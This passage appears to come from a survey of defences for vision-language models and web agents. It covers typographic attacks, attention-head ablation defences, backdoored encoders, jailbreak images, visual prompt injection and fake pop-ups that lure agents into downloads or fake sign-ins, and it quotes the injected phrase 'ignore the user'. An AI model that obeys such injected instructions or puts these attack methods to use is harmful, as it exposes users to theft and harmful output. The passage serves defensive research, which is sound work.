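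*Robust-LLaVA* seems to suggest the opposite. As Westerhoff and colleagues note, it found that an adversarially pretrained encoder made LLaVA more robust to several attacks, including typographic ones. But CLIPA had no adversarial training, and the typographic images in *Robust-LLaVA* came from work on jailbreaks, which aim to elicit a harmful reply rather than make the model misname an object. The robust encoder also made LLaVA much worse at reading, which may explain some of its resistance to written words. None of the 99 encoders in the SCAM comparison had adversarial training. AdvXLCLIP-L does, and it keeps most of CLIP's reading ability, so testing it on SCAM would help show how much of the resistance comes from poor reading.

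A larger language model helped more than a different encoder. All the LLaVA-1.6 models use OpenAI's vulnerable CLIP encoder, yet the 34B version scored 26 points higher than the 7B version on the handwritten words. The 34B version also reads text better, which suggests that a capable language model can recognise a word and still answer the question about the object. Larger models did not always do better, though. Gemma 3 scored 58.1% with 4 billion parameters, 52.0% with 12 billion and 81.7% with 27 billion. Telling the models not to be fooled by typographic attacks made little difference to any of them. The newest models tested date from 2025, and the test asked for a choice between two answers, which is easier than an open description.

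### Switching off the parts that carry text

If the encoder's ability to read text in images causes the problem, one remedy is to remove that ability. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for where in CLIP this reading happens. They added misleading words to ImageNet photographs and trained a simple classifier on the class token after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually through the network, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half.

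The word reaches the class token through attention heads, the units in each layer that move information between parts of the image. Dyslexify finds the responsible heads as follows:

1. Add text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs.
2. For each head, compute the share of the class token's attention to the image patches that falls on the text.
3. Rank the heads by this share and switch them off one at a time, starting with the highest. Switching off a head means setting its contribution to the class token to zero.
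4. Keep a head switched off only if this improves accuracy on images with misleading words.
5. Stop when accuracy on clean images has fallen by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row bring no improvement.

Dyslexify needs no gradients and changes no weights. It switched off 8 of 144 attention heads in ViT-B and 29 of 288 in ViT-L. ViT-L's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 72.2% on ImageNet photographs with misleading words and fell by 0.2 points on clean photographs. In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, added words lowered accuracy on a melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%.

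Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, also take into account what a head transmits. They draw random directions u in the space of a head's output, on the assumption that some will line up with the features of written text. If Aⱼ is the head's attention to patch j, and Vⱼ is how strongly that patch's content points along u, the head's output along u is F = Σⱼ AⱼVⱼ. The effect of a slight increase in the raw attention score for patch j is

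Aⱼ · (Vⱼ − F)

A patch therefore scores highly if the head already attends to it and its content is stronger along u than the head's average. Suppose a head gives 40% of its attention to a text patch with V = 2, and the rest to patches with V = 0. Then F = 0.8, and the text patch scores 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48, while the others score below zero.

The method compares the average positive score on text patches with that on the rest of the image, averages the result over many directions, and selects the heads that stand out in their layer. It then makes the class token ignore all image patches in those heads. The search uses 1,280 unlabelled images and takes less than a minute. Dyslexify's full search, run on different hardware, took about an hour for ViT-B and six and a half hours for ViT-L.

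The next table averages accuracy over five sizes of CLIP. The RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT test sets consist largely of images of objects with words on notes. For the fourth test, Liu and colleagues had an image-editing model add signs, billboards and similar text to ImageNet photographs. Defense-Prefix is an older method that learns an extra word to put before each class name.

| Defence | RTA-100 (%) | Disentangling (%) | PAINT (%) | ImageNet with signs (%) | Clean ImageNet photographs (%) |
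|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 81.4 |
| Dyslexify, small search set | 67.0 | 67.6 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 81.3 |
| Dyslexify, full search set | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | – | 81.0 |
| Concept localisation | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 77.0 | 81.0 |

Concept localisation has the highest average on every typographic test. However, its lead over Dyslexify shrinks when Dyslexify has its full search set, and for ViT-L, Dyslexify was better on both RTA-100 and PAINT. Disentangling and PAINT each have fewer than 200 images, so differences of a few points on them mean little for any one model.

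### The cost to reading

Clean ImageNet photographs rarely require reading, so the last column of the table doesn't show the main drawback, which is a loss of reading ability. Hufe and colleagues measured this loss on a word-recognition test in which CLIP picks the right word from a short list. Dyslexify lowered ViT-B's accuracy from 55.5% to 25.0% and ViT-L's from 65.8% to 35.5%. Hufe and colleagues recommend the modified models only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the value of reading text, which may be true for images of skin lesions but not for street signs or product labels. Liu and colleagues report how their method affects accuracy on ordinary images, but not on reading tests.

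A simpler defence did better than Dyslexify on the same ImageNet photographs with added words. Hufe and colleagues ran a text detector on each image and blurred any text it found. This raised ViT-L's accuracy to 75.1%, compared with 72.2% for Dyslexify, and left the original encoder available for tasks that need reading. The method adds computation for every image and fails if the detector misses the text. The added words were in standard fonts, which are probably easier to detect than handwriting.

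Neither way of switching off heads helps generative models much yet. Dyslexify protects only the class token, but LLaVA uses the patch vectors. Liu and colleagues instead set the selected heads' output to zero for every patch and tested seven generative models on questions about images containing misleading text. Accuracy rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it rose from 70.1% to 71.7%.

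Hufe and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, arguing that none is feasible because typographic attacks are not differentiable. But an attacker can search without gradients, as Square Attack does, by trying many words, fonts, sizes and positions on the defended model and keeping the combination that works best. An attacker could also add small pixel changes to the written word, and switching off a few attention heads gives no evident protection against those.

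### Encoders poisoned during training

An attacker who can influence an encoder's training data can add pictures that contain a particular trigger, such as a small coloured square, with captions that name a chosen class. This can teach the encoder to report that class whenever the trigger appears. The encoder behaves normally on other images, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the problem. There is little reason to expect the losses used in adversarial fine-tuning to remove it. A coloured square changes its pixels by far more than 4/255, so the attack used in fine-tuning is unlikely to reproduce it, and clean fine-tuning images don't contain it. If a fine-tuning image does happen to contain the trigger, FARE trains the new encoder to reproduce the poisoned response, while TeCoA's correct label would work against it. Either method might also weaken the response by accident as the weights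 change, but a defender would have to test for this with the trigger itself, which is usually unknown.

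## Attacks that work when the image is read correctly

All the defences described so far try to repair a model's perception, so that it treats an attacked picture of a cat as a picture of a cat. But a model can perceive an image correctly and still do harm, for example by obeying an instruction that a stranger has written in it. The argument that robust perception can't prevent this has three premises:

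1. Adversarial fine-tuning and consistency methods make a model treat an attacked image like its clean version.
2. They can therefore prevent only harm that depends on the model treating the two differently.
3. Some images cause harm through their visible content, which the model represents correctly.

An attacker can use an unaltered photograph of a street with a sign reading "ignore the user". Because its pixels are unaltered, FARE would treat it as a clean image and preserve its original embedding, including the information about the sign. An accurate encoder passes the words on to the language model, which is what the attacker needs. The model should quote the sign if the user asks for its text, but disregard it if the user asks how many cars are in the street. The right behaviour depends on the user's request, which LLaVA's image encoder does not receive.

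A robust encoder might still block some of these attacks by accident, because FARE and similar encoders make LLaVA worse at reading text in images. That protection shrinks as robust encoders preserve more of LLaVA's reading ability.

### Jailbreak images

A jailbreak makes a model answer a harmful request that it should refuse. In one common form, the request is in the text prompt and the attacker adds an image with optimised pixel changes. The model interprets the request correctly with or without the image, but the altered image features make the language model more likely to comply. A robust encoder should limit the change in those features, but it can't prevent the model from answering harmful requests that it would have answered without the altered image.

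Schlarmann and colleagues tested jailbreak images on LLaVA-1.5 7B with 40 harmful requests. They optimised a separate image against each encoder at each perturbation budget, then counted the requests that the model answered harmfully. The TeCoA and FARE encoders were both trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Change to the image | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 14 | 13 |
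| Up to 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| Up to 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| Up to 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

With perturbations of up to 16/255, the attack added 12 harmful answers when LLaVA used the original CLIP and two when it used FARE. With perturbations of up to 64/255, it added 24 with CLIP and ten with FARE. FARE therefore removed most of the attack's effect, but it did not prevent any of the harmful answers that LLaVA gave with an unaltered image.

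The effect also varied with the kind of request. With the original CLIP, an image altered by up to 16/255 raised the number of harmful answers about people's identity from 4 to 10 out of 11, but raised the number about crime only from 1 to 2 out of 13. The attack optimises the image to make the model produce a small set of derogatory sentences about particular groups, so it works best on requests for similar content.

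Schlarmann and colleagues warn, with good reason, that their jailbreak test "might overestimate robustness". Malik and colleagues found that targeted attacks largely succeeded against their own FARE encoder at 8/255, half the smallest budget in the jailbreak test. An attacker who can make LLaVA write a chosen sentence at 8/255 could probably also make it begin a harmful answer at 16/255. The jailbreak attack may therefore have had almost no effect at 16/255 because it was poor at exploiting FARE's weaknesses. Each column also relies on one image per budget, so one unlucky optimisation run could affect all 40 answers.

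Malik and colleagues ran the same type of attack with about 1,200 prompts chosen to elicit toxic language. They used an automatic classifier to count toxic replies.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 7B | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial instruction tuning | 196 | 252 | 261 |

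The ranking at 16/255 matches the one for captioning under strong attacks, except that Sim-CLIP does better than FARE. Encoders with large-scale adversarial pretraining keep most of their advantage at budgets where FARE loses all of it. However, the table has no row for unaltered images, so we can't tell how many of the remaining 196 toxic replies the attack caused. The original CLIP's count fell when the budget rose from 16/255 to 64/255, so the attack evidently failed to find more harmful images that the larger budgets allowed.

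### Sim-CLIP+

In *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, Hossain and Imteaj (2024) tested Sim-CLIP+, a version of their Sim-CLIP encoder trained with the same loss, on several kinds of jailbreak. They compared it with FARE and with JailGuard, a test-time consistency method that alters the input several times and checks whether the model's replies disagree.

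The table gives attack success rates for two of the attacks. ImgJP optimises the pixels of an image within 16/255. HADES combines a written version of the harmful request with a generated picture and optimised pixel changes.

| Language model in LLaVA | Defence | ImgJP (%) | HADES, violent requests (%) | HADES, toxic requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | None | 28.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 |
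| Llama-2-13B | FARE | 18.3 | 74.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | JailGuard | 21.0 | 65.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | Sim-CLIP+ | 15.0 | 64.1 | 73.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | None | 34.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | FARE | 24.0 | 77.0 | 74.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | JailGuard | 26.0 | 71.3 | 73.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | Sim-CLIP+ | 19.3 | 72.3 | 74.0 |

Sim-CLIP+ cut ImgJP's success rate by nearly half, but HADES still succeeded in 64% to 74% of attempts. This may be because an encoder can suppress optimised pixel changes and still pass on a request written in the picture. HADES uses both, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to its success.

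The ImgJP test used 25 requests, so each request accounts for four percentage points, and Sim-CLIP+ led FARE by about one request. Hossain and Imteaj crafted the ImgJP and HADES images on a different model, MiniGPT-4, so both tests used only transfer attacks.

Their third test, which measured toxic language, is less reliable because two of its figures contradict each other. For the undefended Llama-2 model at 16/255, 48% of replies were reported as toxic, but only 43% as having any of six harmful attributes, one of which was toxicity.

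### Instructions written in an image

Visual prompt injection means placing instructions in an image so that a model follows them as if the user had given them. Unlike a typographic attack, it can work even when the model describes the image accurately.

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, studied how legibility affects such instructions. They rendered 1,000 harmful requests as black text on a white background and told four models to follow the instructions in the image. They also typed the same requests into the prompt. For the three commercial models, they switched off the provider's additional safety filters. The table gives the share of requests each model complied with.

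| Model | Tiny text, 6 pixels (%) | Readable text, 20 pixels (%) | Readable text with random noise (%) | Readable text, heavily blurred (%) | Typed request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2 | 18.0 | 16.6 | 0.7 | 46.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 15.0 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 26.7 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.9 | 43.4 | 41.8 | 25.2 | 48.9 |

Attack success rose as the text became legible and levelled off at a font size of about 10 to 12 pixels. Heavy blur lowered the success rate for every model. Random noise helped LLaVA considerably against optimised pixel changes but made little difference here because the words stayed readable. Two runs at the same font size differed by up to five points, so small differences between columns mean little.

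Balakrishnan and colleagues also measured the distance between each image's embedding and the embedding of the same words as text. Attacks succeeded more often when this distance was small, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93 across font sizes. The researchers suggest that the distance could help detect attacks, but it is an imperfect guide. With one embedding model, text rotated by 30° and moderately blurred text had almost the same distance (1.150 and 1.162), yet Mistral complied with 37.7% of the rotated requests and 73.5% of the blurred ones. A harmless notice would also have a small distance if it were easy to read.

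The experiment mainly measures refusal, because the user's prompt told the model to follow the instructions in the image. A model that follows such instructions only when the user asks it to could still comply. Third-party injection, in which the user asked for something else, needs a separate test.

### Agents that browse and operate computers

An agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as clicking, typing and downloading files. If it obeys an injected instruction, an attacker can steal a password rather than just make the model write a wrong sentence. *SnapGuard* (2026) says this problem arises because agents that work from screenshots cannot tell benign page content from malicious content.

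Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built mock versions of ten websites and added pop-ups that resembled ordinary notices, such as requests to sign in or pass a security check. Clicking the button in a pop-up started a download or led to a page the attacker controlled. The destination was in the page's code but not in the screenshot, so an agent could read every word on the screen correctly and still not see where the button led.

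Both agents in the main test used Qwen3-VL-8B. The computer-use agent saw only screenshots, while the browser-use agent also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. An attack succeeded if the agent requested the file, typed something into the fake sign-in page or granted the permission. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 92.0% of runs for the computer-use agent and 89.3% for the browser-use agent.

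The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked but had no access to its weights. A language model rewrote the pop-up and adjusted the page's appearance in response to the defence's feedback, with at most ten attempts per page. The table shows success rates for some of the defences.

| Defence | Computer use, fixed attack (%) | Computer use, adaptive attack (%) | Browser use, fixed attack (%) | Browser use, adaptive attack (%) |
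|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the agent's prompt (VPI-Bench) | 96.5 | 99.1 | 89.4 | 96.7 |
| Worked examples of cautious reasoning (ICD) | 36.9 | 69.8 | 90.9 | 95.2 |
| Model trained to detect injections (WARD-2B) | 91.5 | 96.1 | 87.0 | 92.0 |
| Screenshot detector (SnapGuard) | 24.3 | 78.3 | 15.9 | 80.6 |
| Check of each action against the task (DeAction) | 60.9 | 88.3 | 70.4 | 74.1 |

The warning did not help. SnapGuard appeared to work well against the fixed attack, but a measure of the screenshot's visual complexity triggered nearly all its alarms. That measure is a poor indicator of whether a request is malicious, and the adaptive attacker could change it by choosing a different background. Adaptive attacks expose the same weakness in the gates that protect CLIP.

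Several of these defences had reduced attack success to nearly zero on older pop-ups that stated the malicious task openly. Detectors trained on obvious instructions evidently miss requests that look like a normal part of using a website.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. The retrained detector stopped every attack, but raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser-use agent. If one pop-up in a hundred were malicious, only about one alarm in 40 would be genuine, even at the lower false-alarm rate. The test used the fixed attack, so an attacker who adapted to the retrained detector might still get past it.

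The main results come from a fairly small open model on mock sites, so the success rates don't apply directly to commercial agents. However, pages that had worked against that model also worked against two other open models, with average success rates between 84% and 95%.

Public competitions test systems closer to those in use. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one in which participants attacked agents through the material the agents processed, including in coding and computer-use tasks. The competition produced a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks covering 41 harmful behaviours, although some models resisted every attempt at some behaviours. The benchmark includes attacks that did not use images, and because it contains only successes, it cannot be used to calculate a success rate. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes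 a recurring series of such competitions, run by the security company Gray Swan, and a three-week public challenge against production agent software.

A robust image encoder could help against a different threat to agents. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) distinguishes attacks that inject instructions for an agent to follow from visual perturbations that change how it interprets the page. If altered pixels make an agent mistake one button for another, that is a failure of perception, which adversarial training addresses. Zhang and colleagues excluded pixel-level perturbations from their benchmark, so its results don't measure this threat.

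### Attacks through the text prompt

An attacker who controls the text prompt does not need to alter the image. The language model's output depends on the prompt as well as the image features, and a robust encoder affects only the features. Schlarmann et al. acknowledge that FARE leaves the language model undefended, and Wang et al. acknowledge the same of DAFT.

Some models are easier to attack with text than with images. In tests by Balakrishnan and colleagues, GPT-4o complied with 35.6% of typed requests but with fewer than 8% at any font size when the same requests appeared in an image. The gap was widest for requests containing strings of characters optimised to defeat refusals. GPT-4o complied with 76.4% of these when they were typed and 4.9% when they were rendered as images. Rendering the strings as an image probably disrupts them because the model no longer receives the exact sequence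 of tokens that the attacker tuned.

Text can also come from a third party. A browser-use agent receives part of a web page as text, so an instruction hidden in the page's code can reach the language model without passing through the image encoder.

### Complementary safeguards

Refusal training teaches the language model to decline harmful requests, whether they arrive as text or in a picture. It is the most direct remedy for the 12 harmful answers that LLaVA gave with an unaltered image. Hossain and Imteaj's results allow a rough comparison, because Llama-2 had much more of this training than Vicuna. Without a defence, ImgJP succeeded on 28% of requests with Llama-2 and 34% with Vicuna, and HADES still succeeded on 84% of violent requests with Llama-2, compared with 96% with Vicuna. The training may not explain the whole difference, because Llama-2 was also nearly twice as large. Refusal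 training offers little protection against a fake sign-in notice, because signing in is not a harmful request.

A second approach is to separate instructions from data. The system marks the user's words as instructions and everything the agent finds on a page as information, and the developer trains the model to follow only the user's instructions. This would deal with the sign reading "ignore the user". It is harder to apply to a task such as filling in a form, where the agent has to do what the page asks. A fake sign-in notice exploits this because it looks like a step in the user's task and doesn't tell the agent to abandon it. Telling a model in its prompt to distrust injected instructions is the weakest form of separation, and results for such warnings are weak evidence about models trained to separate instructions from data.

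Restrictions on an agent's actions work even when the model is deceived. Ordinary software outside the model can block downloads, release a password only to the site it belongs to, or ask the user before a payment. It can also check a link's real destination, which a screenshot doesn't show. Rules like these could stop all three kinds of harm in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, who did not test them.

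DeAction is the closest defence they did test, but it relies on a model to judge whether an action fits the task. It blocked more attacks seeking a permission than attacks seeking a password. It also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the browser-use agent and 5 of 60 with the computer-use agent. A fixed rule is more predictable, but someone must decide in advance what each task requires. If the rule asks for confirmation too often, users may start approving requests without reading them.

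Limiting an agent's permissions also does not prevent harm that the agent can do within them. An agent that is allowed to send email can send a false message, and a model that only describes pictures can mislead its user without taking any action. Reading images correctly still matters here, because no permission rule can detect whether the agent has misread the amount on an invoice it is allowed to pay.
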